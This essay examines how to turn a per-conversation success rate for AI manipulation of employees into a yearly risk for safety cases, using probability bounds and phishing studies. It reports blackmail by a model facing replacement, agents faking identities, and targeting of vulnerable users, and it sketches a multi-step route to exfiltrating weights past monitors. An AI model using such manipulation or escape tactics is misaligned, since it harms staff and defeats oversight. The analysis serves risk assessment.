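# Can repeated AI manipulation attempts on an employee be modelled as independent trials?

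## From a success rate per conversation to a risk per year

Companies that develop advanced AI systems face the risk that AI will manipulate their own employees. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how these companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any public release. During that time, the models and the people who work with them often have access to training infrastructure, security controls, the company's code and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy can run it outside the company's control). By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. An employee with access to such sensitive systems may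 therefore talk to the same AI many times a day, all year.

Suppose the AI is misaligned, meaning it has picked up a goal its developer did not intend. It could attack the company's computers directly or try to influence the employee. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, call the second route a manipulation attack and sort its methods into incentives (such as bribes and threats), persuasion, and deception. In one of their quicker scenarios, the AI finds compromising information about an employee and uses it for blackmail. In a slower one, an AI that assists with safety research earns credibility through useful work, asks for wider access on the grounds that it will speed up progress, and eventually persuades researchers to let it handle its own weights.

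In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that existing systems probably could not sustain a real campaign of this kind, although they cited simulations in which Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, attempted blackmail 84% of the time. The threat has since become less hypothetical. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent with lowered safeguards invented several identities, unprompted, to get human reviewers to approve malicious code.

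Before deploying such a system, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the deployment's risk is acceptably low. Delaney and colleagues recommend one for internal use and list persuasion among the capabilities to report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but leave them wide discretion over the contents. Developers can easily leave out manipulation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a worked example, the "RobotCorp" safety case, with guidance on human insiders, and lists as a surprise that the case does not consider an AI's malign influence over employees.

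A safety case that does consider manipulation has to bound the chance that the AI talks somebody into a harmful act over a period such as a year. But beforehand, a developer can only measure how often the AI succeeds in a test conversation.

### The compounding formula

A manipulation attempt is one conversation in which an AI uses deception, pressure or misleading persuasion to try to get an employee to do something harmful. It succeeds if the employee carries out the harmful act, for instance by handing over a password or running a command. A change of opinion alone does not count. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the share of attempts that succeed.

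Now assume that every attempt has the same p, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the outcome of any other. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so for n attempts:

chance that all n attempts fail = (1 − p)^n

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The second line is the compounding formula. The first line uses both assumptions. Multiplying the probabilities requires the attempts to be independent, and writing the product as a single power requires p to be the same for every attempt.

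When n times p is well below 1, it is a good shortcut for the full formula. For twenty attempts at p = 0.001, the shortcut gives 2% and the full formula gives 1.98%. The product n times p is the expected number of successes, so it can exceed 1, and as it nears 1 it no longer approximates the probability of at least one success well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortcut in a footnote for a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and arrives at a value of 1. That is the correct average number of harmful outputs per day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only about 63%, because some days have more than one and others have none.

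### Two thresholds and the distance between them

Dassanayake and colleagues offer two numbers, both as examples. The first is a pass mark for a suite of manipulation tasks, which requires 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. It is part of what they call an inability argument, which is meant to show that the AI could not manipulate staff even if it wanted to. The second is a risk appetite for the whole deployment, which allows a probability of at most one in a million per year that the model exfiltrates its own weights, meaning that it gets a copy of them out of the company. The paper gives no formula for converting one number into the other. They warn that attacks may unfold over many interactions and compound gradually, which is a reason to doubt that a success rate per attempt is enough.

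The compounding formula is the obvious candidate for converting a success rate per conversation into a risk per year. For example, a model exactly at the pass mark (p = 0.001) might make 20 attempts a day on one employee for 250 working days.

| Working days (illustration) | Attempts, n | n × p | 1 − (1 − p)^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
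| 250 | 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

The chance of at least one success passes 50% after 693 attempts, at the end of the seventh week, and success is almost certain by the end of the year. By the same formula, p would have to be about 2 in 10 billion, or one five-millionth of the pass mark, for 5,000 attempts to carry a total risk of one in a million.

This reading of the pass mark is harsh and partly unfair. The 0.1% is an upper limit, so a model that passes may have a much lower p. If its true rate were one in a million, the risk for the illustrative year would be 0.5%, still 5,000 times the risk appetite. The two numbers also measure different events, because an employee can do what the AI wants without this leading to exfiltration of the weights. If only one success in a thousand led to exfiltration, the required p would rise to 2 in 10 million, and the pass mark would again be 5,000 times too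 high. Moderate changes to the inputs don't close a gap this large.

A developer would need many test attempts to show that p is low. If none succeeds, 99% confidence that p is below 0.001 requires 4,603 attempts, the smallest N for which 0.999^N is at most 0.01. One success raises the number to about 6,600. Dassanayake and colleagues hold that realistic manipulation tests need human participants, so each task would require at least 4,603 conversations with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, about two thirds of whom talked with an AI. A study of that size could show that p is below 0.001 for one task, but not for two. Supporting a p of 2 in 10 billion would take about 23 billion attempts without a success, by the same calculation.

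A test in which no attempt succeeds also gives the developer only an upper limit on the success rate, not an estimate of it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". Their example is a small language model that occasionally writes an insecure comparison of two secret tokens. Neither the original model nor a version trained to write secure code typically failed even once in 2,000 samples, which were therefore too few to show whether the training had helped. Telling the two apart took a few hundred thousand samples. For a fixed relative precision, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, which makes the very low rates in a manipulation safety case so hard to support with direct evidence.

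### Attempts are fewer than conversations

The illustration assumed 20 manipulation attempts a day, but not every conversation includes an attempt. In the formula, n counts only attempts, so a conversation in which the AI only helps with debugging adds nothing to it. The yearly risk therefore depends on how often the AI tries to manipulate as well as how often it succeeds when it tries. If it tries in one conversation out of a hundred, 5,000 conversations contain 50 attempts, and at p = 0.001 the formula gives 4.9% for the year (again an illustration). For the yearly risk to be one in a million at the same p, the AI would have to try no more than once in five million conversations.

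The results of Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a developer cannot reliably measure only one of the two quantities and infer the other. In their studies, participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with one of two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. The first was explicitly told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The second was given only a covert goal and told not to deceive. A control group read static information cards instead. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained at least one manipulative cue, against 8.8% of the second's. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on most measures, but the first did not do significantly better than the second. In finance and health, the first did better on some measures. Across the studies, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict success.

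Neither percentage can be used directly in the formula. Both are shares of responses, not conversations, and because the experimenters supplied the goal, they are poor evidence of how often a model with its own goal would try to manipulate someone. A capable AI could also wait for a tired employee or an urgent deadline. It would then make few attempts, but p for those attempts could be well above the average in a test where it had to try every time.

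### Why the same step works better for model outputs

Research on rare failures of language models makes much the same extrapolation, from a small test to a large deployment, and there it has some record of working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the mismatch in scale: developers evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy it on billions. Each query i has its own probability p_i that an output drawn from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model answers each of n queries once, the chance of at least one bad output is

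1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

which turns into the compounding formula when all the p_i are equal. In practice they are far from equal, and much of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest values. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the top of the distribution. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, fit a straight line that relates a transformed version of each to how rare it is, and extend the line to the size of the deployment. Going from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse landed within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They did not study adversaries who adapt, or deployments whose queries differ in kind from the test queries.

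Broadwater (2026) uses a simpler method in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, which is to send the same prompt many times, treat each answer as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure, and multiply the estimated failure rate by the expected number of queries. Two models with nearly identical scores on a conventional safety test (0.978 and 0.989) had about 19,500 and 7,800 expected failures per 100,000 queries, on a broad definition of failure that includes gibberish. Broadwater calls the independence assumption a practical approximation, since shared server conditions could correlate the answers. The method also leaves out users who adapt and agents that remember. The expected number of failures does not depend on the independence assumption, because averages add up whether or not the events influence one another. But the assumption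 is needed to calculate the chance of at least one failure, which is what a safety case of the kind Dassanayake and colleagues sketch is meant to estimate.

Treating a model's answers as independent trials is a good approximation. The tester sends the same prompt to the same weights with the same settings, and the model keeps no memory of its previous answer, so only the random choice of words differs between draws. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers this way to each of 313 harmful requests. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with a single answer to 74.0%. But the probability of a harmful answer applies only to the exact wording of the request, and innocent rephrasings could shift it by orders of magnitude. Repeated draws are therefore trials with the same probability only while the prompt stays fixed, whereas the wording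 changes in every conversation with an employee.

When testing models, researchers can also estimate rare failures with fewer samples than plain sampling needs. Angell and colleagues steer a copy of the model towards unsafe behaviour, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference using the probabilities that both versions assign to each answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate failure rates around 1 in 10,000. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to the model's word probabilities, then continue in the same direction well past the model's state before that training, until failures are common. They measure the failures there and extrapolate back to rates of about 1 in 100,000, using roughly 1,000 labelled samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion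 as too low to estimate by plain sampling, and 2 in 10 billion is lower still. None of these methods can estimate how often an employee gives in to manipulation, because researchers can't make a more gullible copy of the employee and calculate how much likelier the copy was to give in.

The first conversation can also change how the employee responds to the second. It may make them suspicious, or it may make the next request seem more familiar and ordinary. The employee may also report the first attempt, which may prevent a second, and the AI may keep notes. The chance of success can therefore differ between attempts, so an exact formula needs the chance that each attempt succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. A tester can get close to independence by recruiting a new participant for every conversation, which makes 4,603 defensible as a test size. But such a test measures only first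 conversations, and 4,999 of the employee's 5,000 conversations in the illustration are later ones.

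## Which assumption fails: independence or a constant success rate

Employees remember earlier conversations, so the outcomes of repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent. This matters less for the compounding formula than one might expect, because independence is only one of its four premises, and when it fails, the formula's result is often too high. If the result is far too low, the error comes from the success rate used, most likely because that rate was measured in first conversations and later ones have a higher rate.

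### Four premises and one employee

Random's *Bernoulli Trials*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, lists three assumptions behind such calculations: every trial has two possible outcomes, the trials are independent, and the chance of success is the same each time. According to the chapter, the games in a set of tennis probably violate the last two, because the games affect one another and a player's chance of winning depends on who is serving. A safety case also assumes that the success rate a tester measures among strangers still holds for employees who have talked to the AI many times.

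Suppose an AI tries 100 times to get one employee to paste an access token into the chat. All figures about this employee are illustrative.

An attempt counts as a complete trial only if it ends in a clear success or failure, and a failure doesn't affect later attempts. Some manipulation tests have clear outcomes of this kind, such as Hidden Agenda, mentioned by Dassanayake and colleagues, in which a model tries to trick participants into clicking a suspicious link or running code. But an employee might refuse to paste the token and, to be helpful, let the AI read a configuration file instead. A tester who looks only for the token would record a failure, although the AI now has information it can use next week.

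The formula also gives every attempt the same p, but a real employee's chance of giving in varies from day to day. Suppose the employee is careful in 90 of the 100 conversations, with a 0.01% chance of giving in, and rushed in the other ten, with a 0.91% chance. The average is 0.1%. If the attempts are independent, the true chance of at least one success is 9.55%, while the formula gives 9.52% when p is the average. Averaging unequal rates always makes the result slightly too low, but at rates this small the error hardly matters, as long as the developer averages over the attempts that the AI will really make.

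Now suppose the attempts depend on one another. The AI repeats a single argument 100 times. The employee has a 0.1% chance of finding it convincing the first time, and their reaction never changes. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and so does the whole series, because if the argument fails once it fails every time. The formula gives 9.5%, which is 95 times the correct figure.

Dependence can also raise the risk. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible pretexts would work on the employee, and the AI, not knowing which, tries a different one each time. Each attempt again has a 0.1% chance of success, but ruling out failed pretexts raises the AI's chance over 100 attempts to 100 in 1,000, or 10%, slightly more than the formula gives.

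Finally, suppose the employee's chance of giving in is 0.1% in the first conversation and grows as they get used to approving the AI's requests. The outcomes are still independent if the chance in each conversation depends only on how many conversations came before it, and not on how those ended. The formula fails anyway, because its only input is the rate from the first conversation. Strictly speaking, the premise that this rate also applies to later conversations is part of the constant-rate premise, but separating the two is useful in practice. An average over the right attempts corrects for unequal rates, but testing people who are new to the AI, however many, can't supply that average.

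A developer could try to make later conversations more like the first. One of the safeguards Dassanayake and colleagues propose is memory sanitation, which removes personal information from the AI's context so that it can't build up a profile of the employee. But the employee would still remember the earlier conversations.

### The exact formula

The hazard h_t is the chance that attempt number t succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. For all n attempts to fail, the first must fail, then the second must fail given that the first did, and so on. Multiplying these conditional chances gives

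chance that all n attempts fail = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require independence. Statisticians routinely use it to model the time until an event. Rodríguez's *Discrete Time Models*, a chapter of lecture notes from Princeton, illustrates it with couples trying to conceive. To reach a given menstrual cycle without a pregnancy, a couple must fail to conceive in the first cycle, then in the second given that they failed in the first, and so on up to that cycle.

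This formula still holds if the employee remembers earlier attempts, the AI keeps notes or a colleague gives a warning, because these only change the hazards. If the company shuts the AI off after 30 attempts, for example, the later hazards are zero. However, a developer needs a hazard for each attempt instead of a single success rate.

The hazard is easy to confuse with the marginal probability, which is the chance that attempt number t succeeds, averaged over everything that may have happened before it. The two are equal for the first attempt but can differ after that. When the AI keeps repeating one argument, the second attempt has a marginal probability of 0.1% but a hazard of zero, because the first failure means the argument doesn't work on this employee. When the AI works through 1,000 pretexts, the hundredth attempt has a marginal probability of 1 in 1,000 but a hazard of 1 in 901,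 because 99 pretexts have failed and 901 remain.

With records of repeated conversations, a developer could estimate hazards by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Each attempt up to and including the first success becomes one row of data. The software treats the rows as independent, but Rodríguez stresses that the method doesn't assume they are, because the probability of the observed data has the same mathematical form either way. The method does require that when a series ends without a success, the reason is unrelated to the employee's chance of giving in. An employee who becomes suspicious and reports the AI would violate this condition.

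Comparing three series that start at the same 0.1% hazard shows how much the later hazards matter. In the first, the hazard stays constant. In the second, it rises linearly to 2% at the hundredth attempt. In the third, it falls by about 7% with each attempt, halving every ten attempts.

| Attempts so far (illustration) | Constant hazard | Rising to 2% | Halving every ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
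| 10 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 24.9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 65.3% | 1.5% |

A test of first conversations alone can't distinguish these series, however large it is, because their first conversations are identical. Yet the final risks differ by a factor of more than 40. With the rising hazard, the chance of at least one success passes 9.5% at the 28th attempt. With the halving hazard, it never goes above 1.5%, even after 5,000 attempts. A constant hazard gives 99.3% after the same number of attempts.

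Dassanayake and colleagues suggest allowing for differences between test and deployment with a safety margin large enough to keep the accumulated risk acceptable. For the rising hazard, the margin on p would have to be more than tenfold, because a constant rate would have to be 1.05% to produce the same 65% chance of at least one success over 100 attempts. A developer who has measured only first conversations has no basis for choosing that margin over a twofold or hundredfold one.

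The compounding formula can still set limits on the total risk, even without independence. Setting p to a value that no hazard in the series falls below gives a minimum, and setting it to a value that no hazard exceeds gives a maximum. *TRACE* (2026), a paper about keeping language models safe over long conversations, makes the argument for the minimum: if the chance of an unsafe response, given that none has occurred yet, never drops below a certain level, even a small risk per turn becomes substantial over many turns. For the employee with the rising hazard, the limits are 9.5% and 86.7%. But a first-contact rate is a valid maximum only if the employee never becomes easier to manipulate than in the first conversation, and a valid minimum only if they never become harder to manipulate.

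### How far dependence can move the answer

Marginal probabilities are easier to measure than hazards. A tester can hold the same number of conversations with every participant and record what share gives in at each one, without having to single out those who resisted all the earlier attempts. Write q_t for the marginal probability of attempt t. Then, whatever the dependence among the attempts,

chance of at least one success ≤ q_1 + q_2 + … + q_n

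The number of successes in a series is at least 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 if none does, so its average can't be smaller than the chance of at least one success. That average equals the sum of the attempts' marginal success probabilities, whether or not the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success therefore can't exceed that sum.

This result is called Boole's inequality or the union bound. It can't be tightened without information about the dependence, though it is uninformative when the sum exceeds 1. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives the example of n events, each with a probability of 1/n, of which exactly one always happens. The AI with 1,000 pretexts is a case of this. It is certain to succeed if it tries all of them, and the marginal probabilities add to exactly 1.

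The chance of at least one success also has a minimum, because it can't be smaller than the largest marginal probability. For 100 attempts that each have a marginal probability of 0.1%, the true chance must therefore lie between 0.1%, as with the repeated argument, and 10%, as with the changing pretexts. The compounding formula gives 9.5%, which is close to the top of that range, so dependence can make it up to 95 times too high but at most about half a percentage point too low.

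If the compounding formula uses the true marginal probabilities (with a separate factor for each attempt if they differ), the true chance is never more than about 1.58 times the formula's result. If S is the sum of the marginal probabilities, the formula gives at least 1 − e^(−S), because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x). The true chance cannot exceed S or 1. The ratio of the smaller of these two limits to 1 − e^(−S) is greatest when S is 1, where it equals e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Using all 1,000 pretexts nearly reaches this ratio, since the formula gives 63.2% and the true chance is 100%.

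When S is small, the union bound and the compounding formula give almost the same result. For 5,000 attempts and a total risk of one in a million, both limit p to about 2 in 10 billion. A developer can't relax this very demanding limit by pointing out that real attempts aren't independent, unless they can also show that the dependence lowers the risk.

All of this holds only for the true marginal probabilities. For the employee whose chance of giving in rises to 2%, multiplying the first-contact rate by 100 gives a supposed maximum risk of 10%, but the true risk is 65%. If the outcomes are independent, the true marginal probabilities add up to 1.05, so the correct bound is 100%, which is valid but useless for a safety case.

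### When the formula is too high

Successes are positively associated if any two quantities that never decrease as more attempts succeed have a covariance of zero or more, meaning that they don't tend overall to move in opposite directions. Esary, Proschan and Walkup developed the concept at Boeing in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966) to put a lower bound on the reliability of systems whose components fail and are repaired. They also proved an inequality that shows whether the compounding formula's result is too high or too low.

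Let Y_t be 1 if attempt t fails and 0 if it succeeds. If the successes are positively associated, so are the failures, because reversing both quantities leaves their covariance unchanged. Now compare Y_1 with the product Y_2 × … × Y_n, which is 1 only if attempts 2 to n all fail. Both can only go up as more attempts fail, so their covariance is zero or more. In terms of probabilities, this means

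chance that all n fail ≥ (chance that attempt 1 fails) × (chance that attempts 2 to n all fail)

The same step applies to attempts 2 to n, then to attempts 3 to n, and so on until only single attempts remain:

chance that all n fail ≥ (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) × … × (1 − q_n)

If the attempts are positively associated, the product formula with the true marginal probabilities never underestimates the chance of at least one success.

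Positive association is plausible in several situations. Esary and colleagues show that independent variables are positively associated, and so are quantities that never fall when those variables rise. Attempts are therefore positively associated if each depends on its own luck and on a shared condition that makes all of them more likely to succeed, such as an exhausting month or a lasting tendency to trust machines. The same method covers cases where an attempt's chance of success depends on past outcomes only through the latest one. Attempts are then positively associated if an employee who gave in last time is at least as likely to give in now as one who refused.

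An AI that drops failed pretexts creates the opposite kind of dependence. Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983) prove in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* that the inequality reverses for negatively associated variables, and they apply this result to sampling without replacement, which is equivalent to trying each pretext once. The formula then gives too low a probability, but the factor of 1.58 also limits this error if the marginal probabilities are right.

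With only two attempts, a developer can establish positive association by checking that their covariance is zero or more, as Esary and colleagues show for yes-or-no variables. For two variables in general, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) ranks a covariance of zero or more as the weakest of three criteria and full association as the strongest.

The pairwise check can fail with as few as three attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time, any two are independent, and the total number of successes is always odd. The four possible outcomes, one success in any of the three positions or three successes, are then equally likely. At least one success is certain, but the formula gives 87.5%. The formula can also be too low when the correlations are positive. Suppose the attempts follow this pattern 90% of the time, and the rest of the time all three succeed or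 all three fail, with equal chances. Every pair now has a correlation of 0.1, and the chance of at least one success is 95%, while the formula still gives 87.5%. The chance of at least one success depends on the chance that all the attempts fail, which pairwise correlations alone don't determine when there are three or more attempts.

Ramachandra and Natarajan calculated the maximum risk of at least one success when every pair of attempts is independent. This maximum is the sum of the attempts' success probabilities, minus the largest one times the sum of the others. If the others add up to more than 1, the maximum is 1. For 100 attempts at 0.1% each, it is 9.99%, compared with 10% if the attempts can depend on each other in any way. Proving that all 4,950 pairs are independent would lower the developer's guaranteed maximum by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

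Pairwise independence lowers the maximum chance of at least one success by at most a quarter. Researchers had conjectured that this limit also held for a wider class of measures, but an AI-assisted counterexample with five events disproved this. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, then showed that the reduction can approach 37% for a measure of harm that works like a count of the distinct systems the AI has accessed. Neither reduction would make much difference for a risk appetite of one in a million.

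The compounding formula therefore fails when it applies the first-contact success rate to later attempts that have higher rates, not merely because outcomes are correlated. For the employee with the rising hazard, the result is nearly seven times too low, even if all outcomes are independent.

### An act that takes four steps

An estimate based on the success rate at first contact can be wrong by any factor, because that rate can be zero. Suppose the AI wants an employee to copy the model weights to an outside server, and no employee would ever agree to this in a first conversation. An employee might still agree to it in four smaller steps: let the AI read the logs of a training cluster, let it start jobs there, exempt those jobs from a colleague's review, and approve a "backup" to outside storage. For illustration, assume that each conversation has a 5% chance of getting the employee to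 agree to the next step, and can't gain more than one step.

A tester now recruits 4,603 strangers and has the AI ask each of them for the whole transfer in one conversation. They all refuse, so the model meets the example pass mark of Dassanayake and colleagues, and the estimated success rate p is zero. The compounding formula then gives 1 − (1 − 0)^n, which is zero for any number of attempts n.

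The real chance that the employee completes all four steps is the chance that at least four of the n conversations each get the employee to complete a step. It is zero for three conversations, 1.6% for 20, 24% for 50 and 74% for 100. A cautious developer who uses a success rate of 0.1% per conversation, the test's upper limit, instead of zero gets 9.5% for 100 conversations, still far below 74%.

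In this example, every conversation has the same chance of winning a step, regardless of whether the previous one did. The assumption that fails is that each attempt is a complete trial. An employee may refuse the transfer but grant a new permission, and a test that ends after one conversation can't record what that permission leads to. The exact formula still works because it allows the hazard of the transfer to change, from zero for the first three conversations to about 6 in a million for the fourth and 2.7% for the hundredth.

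Counting the first step as a success doesn't solve the problem. At 5% per conversation, the formula gives a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 conversations, but a success here only means that the AI gets permission to read some logs, which may never harm anyone. A safety case that treated every such permission as a catastrophe would rule out most useful deployments.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) raise a similar concern about AI use in general in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They argue that repeated reassurance, selective exposure and growing personal profiles may enable exploitative influence "without a single clearly harmful event". They present these as mechanisms to investigate, not proven effects, and call for evaluations that track patterns of use over time. The gradual attacks that Dassanayake and colleagues warn of could also escape monitoring designed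 to spot isolated anomalies.

A company could interrupt the sequence by withdrawing all the AI's permissions after every 20 conversations. This would cut the chance of a completed transfer over 100 conversations from 74% to 7.7%, but only if an employee who had granted the permissions before were no more willing to grant them again than the first time.

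## Differences between people and weaknesses they share

Some employees are consistently easier to manipulate than others. This heterogeneity changes the total risk even if no conversation changes how susceptible anyone is. Suppose one employee in ten has a 1% chance of giving in at each attempt, and the other nine never give in. (Figures in this section are illustrations unless they come from a named study.) The average p is 0.1%, so for a randomly chosen employee the compounding formula gives 9.5% over 100 attempts and 99.3% over 5,000. The correct figures are 6.3% and 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the employee is someone who never gives in.

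Susceptible people tend to give in early, so those who have held out are increasingly likely to be resistant. In this example, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 0.1% at the start to 0.04% after 100 refusals, although no employee has become more careful. A company therefore can't conclude from a falling success rate over a series of attempts that its staff are learning.

The same holds for any spread of success rates. Plotted against p, the chance (1 − p)^n that all n attempts fail is a convex curve, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never runs below it. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

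average of (1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − average p)^n

The left side is the true chance that every attempt on a randomly chosen employee fails, and the right side is the chance the compounding formula gives using the average p. The true risk from one randomly chosen employee is therefore never higher than the formula's figure. Averaging understated the risk for the employee who was careful in 90 conversations and rushed in ten, because that series included both kinds of conversation, whereas here the AI faces only one kind of person in each series.

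The inequality assumes that the AI doesn't choose its target. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else. If the AI in the example can find the susceptible employee, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

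### From one employee to ten

Real employees won't fall into two groups, so a smooth spread is more realistic. A beta distribution, a standard way to describe how a probability varies, can represent one. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 99.9, the mean is again 0.1%, but an attempt's chance of success is below 6 in a million for half of employees and above 1% for 2.4% of them. That 2.4% accounts for about 41% of all successes at first contact.

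If each employee's own rate stays fixed, the hazard at attempt t is

h_t = a / (a + b + t − 1)

The chance that the next attempt succeeds halves after 100 refusals and falls to about 2 in 100,000 at the 5,000th attempt. With these probabilities, the exact formula gives a 32.5% chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts on one employee, compared with 99.3% from the compounding formula.

Most of this reduction disappears for a team. If the AI makes 5,000 attempts on each of ten such employees, the chance that all ten resist every attempt is 0.675^10, or about 2%. One susceptible person is enough for the AI to succeed, so the risk is about 98%.

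The size of the reduction for a single employee depends on how much people differ in their chance of giving in. If that chance follows a beta distribution, someone who gave in at the first attempt is (a + 1)/a times as likely to give in at the second as someone who refused. With a = 0.1 the ratio is 11, which is a strong assumption. Repeated phishing tests give some idea of whether it is realistic.

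### Repeated phishing tests

Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks on the link. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses 192,840 such emails, which a university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of them. Those who had clicked on the previous email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't, a ratio of 2.2, which is far below 11.

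Some of that gap may be an after-effect of the click. Clicking led straight to a friendly training page and had no unpleasant consequences, which might have taught people that clicking is safe. Hydari and colleagues put the after-effect at between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that stable differences between people may explain 85–90% of the repeat clicking that a simple analysis would attribute to earlier clicks, but that figure uses the low end of their range. At the high end, which is their main estimate, the same calculation gives only about 30–40%.

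An after-effect of success doesn't matter to a safety case that counts the first success as the disaster, because it comes after that disaster. But it means the ratio of 2.2 probably overstates how much employees differ. A beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 999 has the same 0.1% mean and a ratio of 2. It gives an 83% risk for 5,000 attempts on one employee. So if people differ in their response to manipulation about as much as they do in their response to phishing, these differences lower the illustrative yearly risk from 99.3% to 83%, not to 33%. The true spread could still be wider, because a test that one person in eight fails is weak evidence of how unevenly a one-in-a-thousand weakness is distributed.

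*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, also points to moderate differences between people. It followed 19,789 employees who received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. By the end, 56% had clicked at least once, 25.9% at least twice, 9.8% at least three times and 3.5% at least four times. One person clicked every time. The published results for each email imply an average click rate of 12.7% and about 7.5 emails per person. If everybody had had the same independent chance of clicking, about 64% would have clicked at least once and only about 1% four times or more. Clicks were therefore concentrated in fewer people than the compounding formula implies, but the formula overestimated the share who ever clicked by only about eight percentage points.

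Training made little difference. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to see one of four kinds of training page after a click, or only an error message if they were in the control group. Across all emails, the trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds. People who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

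In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of 14,000 employees that Ho and colleagues describe as the largest of its kind, employees who received training did worse than the control group. Ho and colleagues also describe a study by Gordon and colleagues in which people who had failed at least five tests in two years were given intensive training, but still failed more often than their coworkers in the next five tests. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) notes that such repeat clickers, who seem resistant to any training, appear in different studies and organisations.

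Hydari and colleagues found that the after-effect of a click almost vanished when the training page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and urged people to report suspicious messages. But the university didn't assign these pages at random, and employees who spent longer on a training page had a slightly larger after-effect than those who dismissed it (8.0 points against 6.9). A developer therefore has little basis for assuming that a warning after a failed test will lower the success rate of later attempts on that employee for long.

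A mass email delivers one fixed message, so it is only loosely comparable to a conversation in which an AI can answer objections, learn what persuades a particular employee and try again within the hour. Employees also have reason to distrust an unexpected email, whereas they start conversations with an AI assistant to get its help. Clicking is a smaller step than most harmful acts. In the campaigns where Hydari and colleagues could measure it, only 3.0% of recipients went on to enter their credentials. Click rates are therefore a poor substitute for p, and the 2.2 ratio is at best a rough guide to how much people differ.

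### One model for everybody

In the San Diego trial, the choice of email affected click rates more than the training did. Rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. A persuasive message raises the risk for everybody who receives it.

Suppose an attacker picks one of the ten messages at random and sends it to 20 employees, who otherwise respond independently. The chance of at least one click is about 31% with either of the two weakest messages and almost 100% with the strongest, and it averages 79% over all ten. The compounding formula gives 93% when applied to the average click rate of 12.6%, because it doesn't account for all 20 employees receiving the same message.

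Employees who work with an internal AI all talk to the same model, which is a more basic reason for their outcomes to be correlated. If the model has found an unusually good pretext, it can use that pretext on everyone. The developer also doesn't know exactly how persuasive the model is, and an error in the estimate of p affects every attempt, so it doesn't average out over more attempts.

The beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 99.9 can describe either how p varies between employees or the developer's uncertainty about a single p that all employees share.

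| Attempts (illustration) | Compounding formula | Employees differ | Common p is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 on one employee | 99.3% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 500 on each of 10 employees | 99.3% | 83.4% | 32.5% |
| 1 on each of 5,000 employees | 99.3% | 99.3% | 32.5% |
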